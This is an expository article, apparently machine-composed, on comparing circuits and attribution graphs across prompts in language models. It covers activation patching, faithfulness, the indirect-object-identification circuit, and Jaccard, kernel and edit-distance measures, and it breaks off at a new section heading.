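# Comparing circuits and attribution graphs across prompts to judge whether a language model reuses one mechanism

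## Circuits, attribution graphs and the question of one mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning that explains a neural network's behaviour by the internal steps that produce it. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and explanations of how it does so usually take the form of a graph. The nodes represent parts of the model, and the edges represent how one part influences another. The graph covers a small fraction of the model that accounts for one behaviour, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. Software can now extract such graphs for a single prompt or a whole collection, so researchers can compare the graphs of two prompts to judge whether the model handled both the same way.

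The answer would be useful because nobody can test a model on every prompt it will meet. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, counted better prediction of behaviour on unfamiliar inputs among the gains from understanding mechanisms. Written out, the hoped-for inference has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The model behaved well on the prompts that its testers tried.
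2. The model processes a new prompt by the same mechanism as it processed those.
3. So the model will behave well on the new prompt too.

Ordinary testing supplies premise 1, and researchers compare graphs to support premise 2. The conclusion also assumes that a mechanism that gives good results on the tested prompts will do so wherever the model uses it. The meaning of "the same mechanism" also matters, since the model's processing of two prompts can match under one description and differ under another.

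### From a model to a circuit

Much of the early work used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer. An attention head moves information between token positions by assigning a weight to each earlier token and copying over a transformed version of the information there. Each layer also has an MLP block, which transforms the information at a single position. Attention heads and MLP blocks all read from a running vector called the residual stream and add their outputs to it, so any part can directly influence every later part.

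A model's computation graph has attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes and the direct influences between them as edges. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a small subgraph that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. Researchers can also divide the graph into finer nodes. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) mentions using single neurons, or a separate node for each component at each token position. The choice of nodes limits what a later comparison can show, because a graph without token positions looks the same whether a head acted on the second word or the ninth.

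To learn which edges matter, researchers use ablation: they replace a part's activation with some other value and see what changes. Take the prompt "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are", and a corrupted twin, "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". One runs the model on the first prompt, overwrites the activation on a single edge with its value from the second, and measures how far the preference for "are" falls. With M for that preference, the edge from part i to part j gets the score

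s(i→j) = M(normal run) − M(run with the edge i→j overwritten),

in the notation, slightly simplified, of the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). The procedure goes by several names. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) uses "activation patching" and lists interchange intervention, causal mediation analysis and causal tracing as earlier labels for the technique.

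Some researchers replace an activation with zero instead of a value from another prompt. But later parts of the model may rely on the activation's usual average level, and Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results. They instead used averages over a reference set of prompts. An average removes information that varies across that set, such as which name a head outputs, but keeps what is constant, such as the fact that the head outputs a name. The result of an ablation therefore depends on both the model and the reference set.

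Most automated methods follow a recipe set out in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026). They score every edge on every prompt in a dataset, average the scores over the prompts, and keep the smallest set of top-ranked edges that preserves the behaviour well enough. ACDC and EAP-IG appear often in the literature. ACDC, from Conmy and colleagues, works backwards from the output, patching one edge at a time and deleting the edge if the model's predictions shift by less than a fixed threshold. EAP-IG, from Hanna and colleagues, estimates all the patching effects from gradients, averaged over several blends of the clean and the corrupted prompt, so it doesn't need a separate run for each edge.

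ACDC kept 68 of some 32,000 edges on a task where GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. Gradient estimates take less compute but are less accurate. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), scores from EAP, the simpler forerunner of EAP-IG, correlate only modestly with real patching scores on one task (R² of about 0.27), but EAP recovers known circuits better than ACDC does because the order of the edges matters more than their exact scores.

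The recipe produces a task-level circuit, which is one circuit for the whole dataset. Rai and colleagues point out that the averaging step treats every prompt as an instance of the same computation, and that the procedure cannot return two circuits even if the prompts use two. A task-level circuit therefore cannot be evidence for premise 2, because the averaging step already assumes it. Evidence for premise 2 requires either separate circuits for separate sets of prompts or per-prompt circuits, each traced for a single prompt.

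### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the standard check on a circuit. One ablates everything outside the circuit and asks how much of the behaviour survives. In the form that Rai and colleagues use,

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

where m is the measured behaviour, usually a difference between the scores (logits) that the model gives to a right and a wrong answer. G is the full model, C the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ the model with all of it ablated.

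Suppose, with invented figures, that the full model prefers "are" to "is" by 4.0 on "The keys on the cabinet". Replacing every activation with its value from the singular prompt lowers the preference to −2.0. Making the replacement only on edges outside the circuit gives 3.1. Then f = (3.1 + 2.0) / (4.0 + 2.0) = 0.85, the level Hanna and colleagues aimed for with circuits containing 1 to 2 per cent of the edges. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the fully ablated model. Values rise above 1 when the ablation removes parts that reduced the preference for the right answer, and fall below 0 when the circuit does worse than the fully ablated model.

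High faithfulness does not establish that a circuit is all that the model uses. Wang and colleagues give the toy example of a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and answers correctly if either works. Ablating everything except one of these circuits gives perfect faithfulness, even though the full model used both. A search might return one circuit for one prompt and the other for the next, so the graphs would differ even though the model did the same thing both times.

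### Attribution graphs

Attention heads and MLP blocks are large components that serve many unrelated purposes. Single neurons do too, to a lesser degree. Finer-grained methods therefore use features, which are learned directions in the model's activations. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as the end of a plural subject or the state of Texas. A transcoder is trained to replace an MLP block and computes the block's output through such features, only a few of which are active at a time.

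In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used transcoders to build attribution graphs, each for a single prompt.

1. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which every feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
2. They put the transcoder in place of the MLP blocks. The resulting "replacement model" is imperfect: for an 18-layer test model, the largest transcoder led to the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts.
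3. For the prompt under study, they added the missing remainder back at each layer and position as an error term. They also fixed the attention patterns (the weights that heads give to tokens) and the normalisation factors at the values from the original model's run. The outputs then agree exactly with the original's on that prompt.
4. With those quantities fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is linear. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight a(s) × w(s→t), where a(s) is how active s is and w(s→t) sums the linear paths from s to t. The incoming edges of a feature add up to its input before the activation threshold.

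The graph has four kinds of nodes: input tokens, active features, errors and possible outputs. Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges, so researchers prune the graph and then usually group features that appear to play the same role into supernodes. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that carries out this procedure on models of up to 14 billion parameters but leaves the grouping to the user.

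Attribution graphs leave out some of the model's computation, so matching graphs may not mean matching mechanisms. Error nodes represent whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. They feed into other nodes but have no incoming edges, so nothing can be traced back past them. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a request for malware written in scrambled spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the model's refusal came from.

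The other gap comes from the fixed attention patterns. An attribution graph shows what information a head moved from one token to another, but not why the head attended to that token. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph for this prompt runs from the earlier "Sally" straight to the output. It omits the key step, in which a head finds "Sally" because the word before it matches the current word, "Aunt". Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to features on option B but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Two prompts could have identical attribution graphs and differ only in why the heads attended where they did.

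The substitute may also reach the right output by a different mechanism from the model's. Ameisen and colleagues tested for this by perturbing the features in both. The effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew over further layers. They treat the graphs as hypotheses to confirm by intervening on the original model.

Even an accurate attribution graph covers only a single run. In a joint report by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call these graphs "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it cannot directly show how the model computes x + y for any x and y. In their example, graphs of addition contain features that resemble entries in a lookup table, one for each combination of inputs, while other researchers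 have evidence that models represent numbers on a helix and add by trigonometry. The transcoder may reproduce the sums but misrepresent how the model computes them.

### Indirect object identification

The standard test case for circuits is a small grammatical task called indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". Researchers call this order of names ABBA, counting the answer as the last name. Swapping the first two names gives "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which has the same answer but the order BABA. Wang and colleagues generated prompts by inserting random names, places and objects into 15 templates, each in both orders. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the other name on 99.3 per cent of them.

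In "Interpretability in the Wild" (2022), Wang et al. describe a circuit of 26 attention heads that finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. They located the heads by working back from the output, patching only along chosen paths, and sorted them into seven types.

| Head type | Role on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" |
|---|---|
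| Previous-token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", look back to the first and signal that the name is a repeat, and where it stood |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", look to the word after the first "John" and supply the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | At the end of the prompt, read the signal from the second "John" and steer the name-mover heads away from that name |
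| Name-mover heads | At the end of the prompt, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name-mover heads | Push against the name they attend to, which lowers the model's confidence |
| Backup name-mover heads | Take over the copying when a researcher ablates the name-mover heads |

Wang and colleagues did not expect to find backup heads. When they ablated all three name-mover heads together, the preference for the right name fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads compensated. The full circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's performance, with an average logit difference 0.46 below the model's 3.56. Some deliberately chosen ablations still produced large gaps between circuit and model, so the account was incomplete by the researchers' own test. They also did not analyse the MLP blocks, though ablating every MLP block after the first layer makes the model fail at the task.

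The IOI circuit is a task-level circuit, which matters for comparisons across prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over both name orders and all the templates, so their result could not show whether the model handles ABBA and BABA prompts differently. Attribution graphs also miss the role of the S-inhibition heads, because these heads work by changing where other heads attend.

### Five things "the same mechanism" can mean

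Two prompts may share components, edges, signals, an algorithm or an input-output function, and people have called each of these the same mechanism.

The weakest claim about a model's internals is that two circuits share components, meaning that the same heads, MLP blocks or features appear in both. Sharing edges also requires the same connections between those components. Circuits can share components without sharing edges, as the induction heads in the IOI circuit show. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, these heads find what followed the current token last time and raise the probability that it comes next. On an IOI prompt, the same heads pass the location of the first "John" to the S-inhibition heads. A list of heads would show an overlap between the two prompts, while a list of edges should show that the heads' output goes to different places.

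Two prompts can use the same edges but send different signals along them. A signal is the low-dimensional content that one component writes and a later attention head reads. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads send the name-mover heads two signals, the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence. They took the S-inhibition heads' output from a prompt with the first two names swapped (from BABA to ABBA, or the reverse) and inserted it into the original run. The repeated name was the same in both prompts, so only the position signal was wrong. The logit difference dropped from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now favoured the wrong name. Inverting only the name signal reduced the difference to 1.77.

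*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) later traced GPT-2 small's circuit for each prompt, with signals as the edges, and reached a compatible result. Head 9 in layer 9, one of the name-mover heads, appears in the circuits for both name orders but receives markedly different signals in each.

An algorithm is a description of the steps that does not mention which parts carry them out. Matching signals do not settle which algorithm a model uses, because several algorithms may fit the same signals on the prompts examined so far. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the relation between circuits and algorithms is many-to-many. In IOI, for example, "output the name that occurs only once" and "output the name that is not the subject of the last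 clause" give the same answer on every standard prompt, and the same signals between heads are consistent with both. The two rules differ only when both names are repeated. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the opening introduces John and Mary, the next sentence is "Mary had a good day", and the unfinished ending has John giving someone a bottle of milk. The clause rule still gives "Mary", but the repetition rule gives no answer because neither name occurs only once.

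Wang and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2 small. The model preferred the wrong name on 23.4 per cent of prompts where the added sentence repeated "Mary", against 0.7 per cent of the standard prompts. Adding a sentence does not by itself explain the errors, because the error rate was 0.4 per cent when the sentence repeated "John" instead. The result is consistent with a model that relies heavily on detecting repeats, though it still finds the right name on most of the "Mary" prompts, and Wang and colleagues say that they do not fully understand what happens on them. If the model is running its usual algorithm here, that algorithm no longer agrees with the task's input-output rule. This is a problem for the unstated assumption behind the inference, because a mechanism with a near-perfect record can carry over intact to a new prompt and still fail there if the record contained no prompt of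 that kind.

Conversely, systems can share an input-output function but compute it by different mechanisms. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four sort the list and check the result, and two count to find duplicates. The researchers built 100 networks for each algorithm, all at least 96 per cent accurate. Correct answers alone did not distinguish the sorting networks from the counting networks, but the similarity of their internal representations did. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter example, in which a network with a feedback loop and one without have exactly the same output probabilities for every input at the moment of response. No number of input-output trials can distinguish them, but recording a single internal unit does so in about 17 trials, at odds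 of 20 to 1.

He and colleagues also applied the interchange intervention to trained language models (copying an internal activation from one prompt's run into another's, here to see whether the second run then gives the first prompt's answer). Transferring the IOI answer requires copying activations from three attention heads in GPT-2 small, but from only two in each of five models with the same architecture and nearly the same accuracy. Those five differ from one another only in their random starting point. These comparisons are between models, whereas premise 2 concerns two prompts in one model, but there too, good answers on both prompts are no evidence that the model reached them the same way.

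Only some of the five senses are useful in premise 2. A shared input-output function would make the argument circular, since the argument is meant to predict the output on the new prompt. Shared components are too weak, as the induction heads show. A shared algorithm would give the strongest support, but no graph shows it directly, so researchers have to infer it from the parts, edges and signals on the prompts they have. Most comparisons start instead by counting the nodes or edges that two graphs share, often expressed as a Jaccard similarity (the number of items two sets share, divided by the number in either).

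## How two circuits are matched and scored

Comparing two arbitrary graphs requires first deciding which nodes correspond. For circuits from a single language model, the correspondence is mostly known already. Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has the same weights on every prompt, and a transcoder feature keeps its layer and index number. One can therefore write each circuit as a list of named parts or connections and count the entries that two lists share. *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* (2025), a benchmark on data structures, similarly fixes the set of nodes in its graph tasks so that it can compare edges directly, because exact graph matching is generally intractable.

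### Scores for graphs with named parts

Suppose a search returned a small circuit for each of two prompts. A, B, C and D are attention heads, and Out is the model's output. The weights are invented and show how much each edge adds to the preference for the right answer. A zero means the circuit lacks that edge.

| Edge | Circuit 1 | Circuit 2 | Smaller weight | Larger weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
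| A→C | 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| A→D | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B→C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B→D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C→Out | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| D→Out | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 21 | 20 | 16 | 25 |

With x and y for an edge's weights in circuits 1 and 2, the usual measures give these scores:

| Measure | Definition | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity of nodes | shared nodes / nodes in either circuit | 4/5 = 0.80 |
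| Jaccard similarity of edges | shared edges / edges in either circuit | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Weighted Jaccard similarity | Σ min(x, y) / Σ max(x, y) | 16/25 = 0.64 |
| Containment of circuit 1 in circuit 2 | shared edges / edges in circuit 1 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Containment of circuit 2 in circuit 1 | shared edges / edges in circuit 2 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Cosine of edge weights | Σxy / (√Σx² × √Σy²) | 132/140.1 = 0.94 |

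The node score is high because the circuits use nearly the same heads. The edge score is lower because head D gets its input from B in circuit 1 and from A in circuit 2. Plain Jaccard similarity counts the weak edge D→Out as much as the strong edge C→Out. Cosine similarity instead multiplies the weights, so the two strongest edges supply 129 of the 132 in its numerator, and differences among the weak edges barely affect the score.

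The measures also respond differently to signs and scale. Suppose C→Out had a weight of −9 in circuit 2, so the connection favoured the right answer on one prompt and opposed it on the other. The Jaccard similarity of edges would stay at 0.50, but the cosine would fall to −0.21. Weighted Jaccard similarity needs non-negative weights, so in practice people use absolute values, which also hide the reversal. Doubling every weight in circuit 2 lowers weighted Jaccard similarity from 0.64 to 0.42 but leaves the cosine unchanged. Dividing each circuit's weights by their total beforehand removes this dependence on scale.

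Circuit size affects the score even more. If a 50-edge circuit lies inside a 150-edge one, the two share 50 edges out of 150, so their Jaccard similarity is only 0.33. Jaccard similarity cannot exceed the smaller circuit's size divided by the larger's. Containment distinguishes nested circuits from real disagreement because here it is 1 for the smaller circuit and 0.33 for the larger. Even when circuits are the same size, Jaccard scores can look low to someone unfamiliar with the measure. Two 200-edge circuits that share half their edges also score 0.33.

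Differences in circuit size complicate the results in *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026). Mahale extracted circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small under 7,561 combinations of analysis settings. He found a mean Jaccard similarity of 0.14 and a median of 0.04, and describes the circuits as nearly disjoint. But they ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and his counts imply that about 18 per cent of the pairs compare a 10-edge circuit with a 10,000-edge one. Such a pair cannot score above 0.001, even if the larger circuit contains the smaller. Measuring containment, or comparing only circuits of the same size, would show how much of the low median is due to different edges rather than different sizes.

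### The overlap to expect by chance

Two unrelated circuits will share a few edges by accident. If the model has E edges and each circuit is a random selection of k of them, an edge has a probability of k/E of being in either one. On average the circuits share k²/E edges, and together they contain 2k − k²/E. Dividing one by the other gives a chance level for the Jaccard similarity of

k / (2E − k).

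Two circuits of 200 edges each, drawn at random from the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, share 1.2 edges on average, which gives a chance level of 0.0031. The chance level rises with circuit size, reaching 0.18 when each circuit has 10,000 edges.

Node overlap has a much higher chance level than edge overlap, because GPT-2 small has only 156 attention heads and MLP blocks. Mahale found that a random draw of 1,000 edges touches all 156. Two random circuits of that size would therefore have a node similarity of 1 and an edge similarity of about 0.016. Two large circuits may "use the same heads" by chance, whatever the prompts are.

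Mahale's mean of 0.14 is about 45 times the chance level for a 200-edge circuit, the median size in his collection. He adds that beating chance at this scale is not evidence of much. One reason is that random selection treats all edges alike, whereas real circuits may share general-purpose parts that the model uses for almost any text. Similarly, in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) observed that certain attention heads in an image classifier appeared in the circuits for many classes of object. A high overlap between two IOI prompts is therefore more informative if an IOI prompt and a subject–verb agreement prompt overlap much less.

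Banerjee and colleagues build that control into their score. They extract one circuit for each class of image, such as dogs, in each visual style, such as photographs or paintings. The score is the average similarity between circuits for the same class in two styles, minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes. Parts that appear in every circuit raise both averages, so their effect on the score largely cancels. The same subtraction would work for language prompts, with tasks in place of classes.

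Some evidence links circuit overlap to how fine-tuning on one task affects another. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reforming the Mechanism*, studied patterns of propositional logic, such as inferring "A implies C" from "A implies B" and "B implies C". They extracted a task-level circuit for each pattern with EAP, then fine-tuned the model on one pattern and measured how much its accuracy on another changed. The change was larger when the two circuits were closer. This held for Jaccard distance, a weighted edit distance and optimal transport (how far one circuit's weight must be moved to match the other's).

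Lei and colleagues call this the Circuit-Interference Law and describe the relation as proportional, but they report a negative correlation between distance and interference. Patterns with similar wording might have similar circuits and interfere with each other under fine-tuning even if the shared edges don't cause the interference. The circuits are also task-level, so the result supports labelled overlap as a meaningful way to compare two sets of prompts, but it does not establish what score would justify treating two single prompts alike.

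### Lining up token positions

Labels become less certain once the nodes include token positions. An attribution graph has a separate node for each token where a feature is active, so one feature may have several nodes in the same graph. *CRaFT* (2026), a method for selecting the features behind a model's refusals, therefore distinguishes a node, which has a layer, a token position and a feature number, from a feature, which has only a layer and a number.

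*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compares attribution graphs for the same concept at adjacent layers of a model, one prompt at a time. The Jaccard similarity between these graphs is low in the early layers and settles at about 0.9 from layers 8 to 12 onwards. Both graphs draw on the same tokens and largely the same pool of active features, so graphs from two different prompts should not be expected to score as high.

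Raw token positions are poor labels for matching nodes across prompts. One extra token at the start shifts every later token by one position, so nodes whose labels include a position no longer match their counterparts. The Jaccard similarity can then drop close to zero even if the model's processing is otherwise unchanged.

The easiest remedy is to discard positions and merge all of a feature's nodes into one. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) does this for attribution graphs of image generators, reducing them from a median of about 10,000 nodes to between 900 and 1,000. Summing a feature's contributions over all positions preserves the total exactly. But Mazur and colleagues point out that if a feature raises a target at one position and lowers it at another, its merged weight can be near zero. They record where each feature was active, but not how much it contributed at each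 position.

In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured how much merging positions distorts the ranking of edges in GPT-2 small on IOI. They ranked the edges twice from the same EAP scores. One ranking summed the absolute scores over positions, so positive and negative scores could not cancel. The other summed the signed scores over positions before taking absolute values. The top 1 per cent of edges differed by 17.1 per cent between these two rankings, compared with 3.9 per cent between rankings from different subsets of the data.

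Merging positions also overrates edges that have a small effect at many positions relative to edges with a large effect at one. Haklay and colleagues tested this by comparing each edge's summed absolute scores with its highest absolute score at any position. The top 1 per cent of edges differed by 17.5 per cent between the two methods, against 3.6 per cent for the control. Two circuits extracted without positions may therefore agree or disagree partly because of how the scores were added up.

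Their alternative, position-aware edge attribution patching, gives each head and MLP block a separate node at every token position. Edges between positions belong to attention heads, and each comes in three kinds. A head's query and key together determine how much it attends to an earlier token, and its value is the information that it copies from there. To score one such edge, the method replaces a single query, key or value with its counterpart from a corrupted prompt, recomputes the head's output and estimates the effect on the answer:

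score ≈ (z* − z) · ∇M,

where z and z* are the head's outputs before and after the replacement, M is the preference for the right answer, and ∇M is the gradient of M with respect to that output. The query and key edges register changes in where a head attends, which attribution graphs with fixed attention patterns leave out. The price is a much larger graph. For IOI prompts GPT-2 small has on average about 593,000 edges instead of 32,491, and Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, has almost 26 million. Chance overlap shrinks accordingly, to about 0.0002 for two 200-edge circuits in GPT-2 small.

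Prompts of different length still need a common set of positions. Haklay and colleagues supply one with a schema, which divides each prompt into labelled spans. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the word "war" can have the label "Subject". In another prompt "Black Plague" gets the same label, although it takes up more tokens. The method then works in three steps:

1. It scores the edges between individual tokens on each prompt.
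2. It adds up all the scores that run from one span to another for the same pair of model components.
3. It averages these sums over the prompts and builds a circuit whose positions are spans.

Contributions inside a long span can still cancel at step 2, so the choice of spans matters. Haklay and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write and apply the schemas, then compared the results with schemas written by people. On the task of completing a war's end date, Claude put all four digits of the start year in one span, while the human schema separated the first two digits from the last two. When the researchers also gave Claude the tokens that most affected the answer, it split the year the same way.

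They tested the circuits on the date task, on IOI and on Winobias, a set of sentences that tests whether a model links pronouns to professions by gender stereotype. They found each circuit using 500 prompts and tested it on another 500, mainly by checking whether its top next token matched the full model's. On all three tasks, position-aware circuits reached high agreement at much smaller sizes than position-blind ones, and on the date task they needed orders of magnitude fewer edges. A position-blind circuit that includes an edge must include it at every position, so much of the reduction comes from dropping copies that have little effect. Schemas written with the extra token information did about as well as human-written ones.

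These tests measured how well one circuit reproduces the model. Haklay and colleagues did not use spans to score the similarity between circuits, but spans are better labels for that purpose than raw positions. An edge from head 5 at the second "John" to head 8 at the end of the prompt can be matched to its counterpart in a longer prompt, because the names of both ends don't depend on prompt length.

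The spans must come in the same order in every prompt, however, so Haklay and colleagues treat ABBA and BABA prompts as two datasets. A schema could cover both by putting the two opening names under one label, but that would mix the signals from the right and wrong answers. One can instead extract a circuit from each dataset and match the circuits' edges by span label. Even then, a perfect score may be impossible, because information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. An edge from "Mary" to the first "John" can exist in "When Mary and John went to the store" but not when the names swap places.

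### Grouping features into supernodes

Matching features raises a different problem, because a transcoder may spread one concept over several features. Two prompts can both involve Texas but activate different Texas features, so the labels differ even though the concept is the same. Grouping the features into supernodes before matching can fix this, but the analyst's choice of groups then affects how similar the graphs look.

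The prompts "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and "The capital of the state containing Oakland is" might each produce a graph with 12 features, sharing 4 that respond to "capital" and "state". The Jaccard similarity is then 4/20, or 0.20. An analyst who groups features by concept might name the supernodes "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin" in one graph, and "capital", "state", "Oakland", "California" and "say Sacramento" in the other. Two of the eight distinct names match, so the score is 0.25. If the analyst groups the same features by role instead, both graphs contain "capital", "state", "named city", "its state" and "say the answer", and the score rises to 1 although only the grouping has changed.

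Both scores are valid, but they measure different things. The feature score compares the model's actual parts, while the role score comes closer to measuring whether the model uses the same algorithm on both prompts. However, using a role label such as "its state" already assumes that the Texas features do for Dallas what the California features do for Oakland, so matching labels are not evidence for that assumption. An interchange intervention could provide evidence by testing whether putting the California activations into the Dallas run changes the answer to "Sacramento".

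Grouping by hand is also slow, taking one to two hours for a full graph. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, automated it for Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model. GPT-5 mini describes each feature based on five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named supernodes, assigns the remaining features in batches, and merges or drops groups. Annotating a heavily pruned graph of about 80 nodes costs 3 to 6 cents, and annotating one of about 585 nodes costs 61 cents.

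Patel and colleagues checked the groups against 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, another language model was given a supernode's description and had to pick which of ten candidate features belonged to that supernode. It chose correctly 81 per cent of the time for automatic groups drawn from the top 50 features, 67 per cent for human groups and 22 per cent for random groups. A test with text samples showed no difference between automatic and human groups. These tests measure whether a description fits a group's members, but features with similar descriptions may still do different things in the model.

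The tests on two-step questions like the Dallas prompt provide better evidence on that point. The pipeline found a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 graphs. It missed suitable features in two of the other three graphs, and the third had none. Suppressing the supernode reduced the probability of the right answer, and doubling its activation increased that probability.

Automated annotation makes it feasible to compare hundreds of graphs, and Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 from Wikipedia passages. They used the annotations to look for interesting graphs but did not match graphs with one another. Matching would need a further step, because the pipeline adapts its groups to the prompt. It may keep Texas separate and merge neighbouring southern states on the Dallas prompt, but put a Texas feature in the merged group on a prompt about Atlanta. The same feature would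 then have two supernode labels, and the supernode score would show a difference that the feature score does not.

One could avoid this by grouping the features from all the prompts once and applying the same groups to every graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) checks directly whether features shared by two graphs fall into the same supernode. The pipeline also ignores each feature's layer and token position and the edges between features, and its labels for arithmetic were too coarse to capture known structure. Patel and colleagues mention an alternative by Arora and colleagues that clusters neurons by their attribution profiles instead of by descriptions, so the grouping uses evidence from the graph.

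Error nodes can't be treated this way, because an error node's label gives its layer and perhaps its position, but nothing about its content. Two error nodes at layer 12 match by name even if the missing computations have nothing in common. These matches can greatly inflate the score. If two graphs each have 30 features and share 10, their similarity is 10/50, or 0.20. Adding one error node for each of 26 layers to both graphs raises it to 36/76, or 0.47. Leaving error nodes out of the score avoids this, but one should then also state how much of each graph's influence passes through them.

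### Comparing shapes without names

Some measures ignore node names and compare only the shape of two graphs, sometimes including the edge weights. These measures are necessary for comparing different models, which have no node names in common. They may also be useful within one model for cases such as Dallas and Oakland, where the two graphs might have the same pattern of connections even though they share few features.

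Graph edit distance is the lowest total cost of the node and edge insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one graph into another. The user sets the cost of each operation. If each edit costs 1 and the heads keep their names, the distance between the invented circuits above is 4, because turning circuit 1 into circuit 2 requires deleting B and its two edges and adding A→D. If names are ignored, the distance falls to 2, because only A and the edge A→C need to be deleted. This leaves B feeding C and D, which both feed Out, the same shape as circuit 2 with B in the place of A. However, this match treats two different heads as the same and deletes an edge with a weight of 8.

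Exact computation is also impractical for most circuits. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (2026) gives a worst-case running time that grows as m^m, where m is the number of nodes in the larger graph. *GRAIL* (2025) puts the practical limit for exact values at about 10 nodes. Patel and colleagues' most heavily pruned attribution graphs had 40 to 80 features, so applying the measure to them would require approximation.

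Graph kernels count smaller structures that two graphs have in common. Banerjee and colleagues tried three. A random-walk kernel counts matching paths along the edges, in their case up to five steps, with less weight for longer ones. A treelet kernel counts small branching patterns. An optimal-transport kernel finds the cheapest way to move the nodes of one graph onto those of the other. To put the results on a scale from 0 to 1, they divide the kernel value K for two graphs by the geometric mean of each graph's value with itself:

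K(G₁, G₂) / √(K(G₁, G₁) × K(G₂, G₂)).

Their kernels take the importance of each node and the weight of each edge, but not the node's identity, so they can match paths that run through different nodes. In the invented pair, circuit 1 has three two-step paths to the output and circuit 2 has two, but only A→C→Out appears in both. A kernel that compares only shape can match any of circuit 1's three paths with either of circuit 2's two.

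Across 48 image classifiers, the score that Banerjee and colleagues built from kernel similarities had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on an unfamiliar visual style. The treelet kernel was best at separating same-class from different-class circuits. These circuits consisted of selected neurons and attention heads from a few layers of each network, so the results may not hold for attribution graphs, which have hundreds of features, error nodes and token positions.

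A motif profile records how often each small wiring pattern, usually of three nodes, occurs in a graph compared with randomised graphs that keep each node's number of connections. Biologists developed the technique for networks such as those of interacting genes. It ignores node names and usually edge weights. Three nodes allow 16 patterns of directed edges, but information only moves forward in one pass through a language model, so patterns with a loop or a two-way connection cannot occur. That leaves six patterns, one of which has no edges. Graphs for quite different tasks may therefore have similar profiles because of the architecture.

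*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) applies statistics of this kind to attribution graphs to analyse why models give wrong answers when answering from retrieved documents. The statistics include each graph's density, longest path, ratios of three-node patterns and highest PageRank (a measure of how central a node is). Deciding whether two prompts share a mechanism is a different problem, because two prompts could fail for different reasons and still have similarly shaped graphs.

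No published study appears to have validated edit distance, graph kernels or motif profiles as tests of a shared mechanism on attribution graphs. Validating one would require pairs of prompts for which interventions had already shown whether the model used the same mechanism. The measure would then have to distinguish the pairs that share a mechanism from those that don't better than a count of shared features does.

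## Indirect-object-identification circuits under changed templates

IOI suits comparisons across prompts because researchers can reword the prompt, swap the names or repeat them without changing the right answer. Some kept the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small and ran it on altered prompts. Others traced a new circuit for each prompt and compared the circuits.

### Repeating the other name

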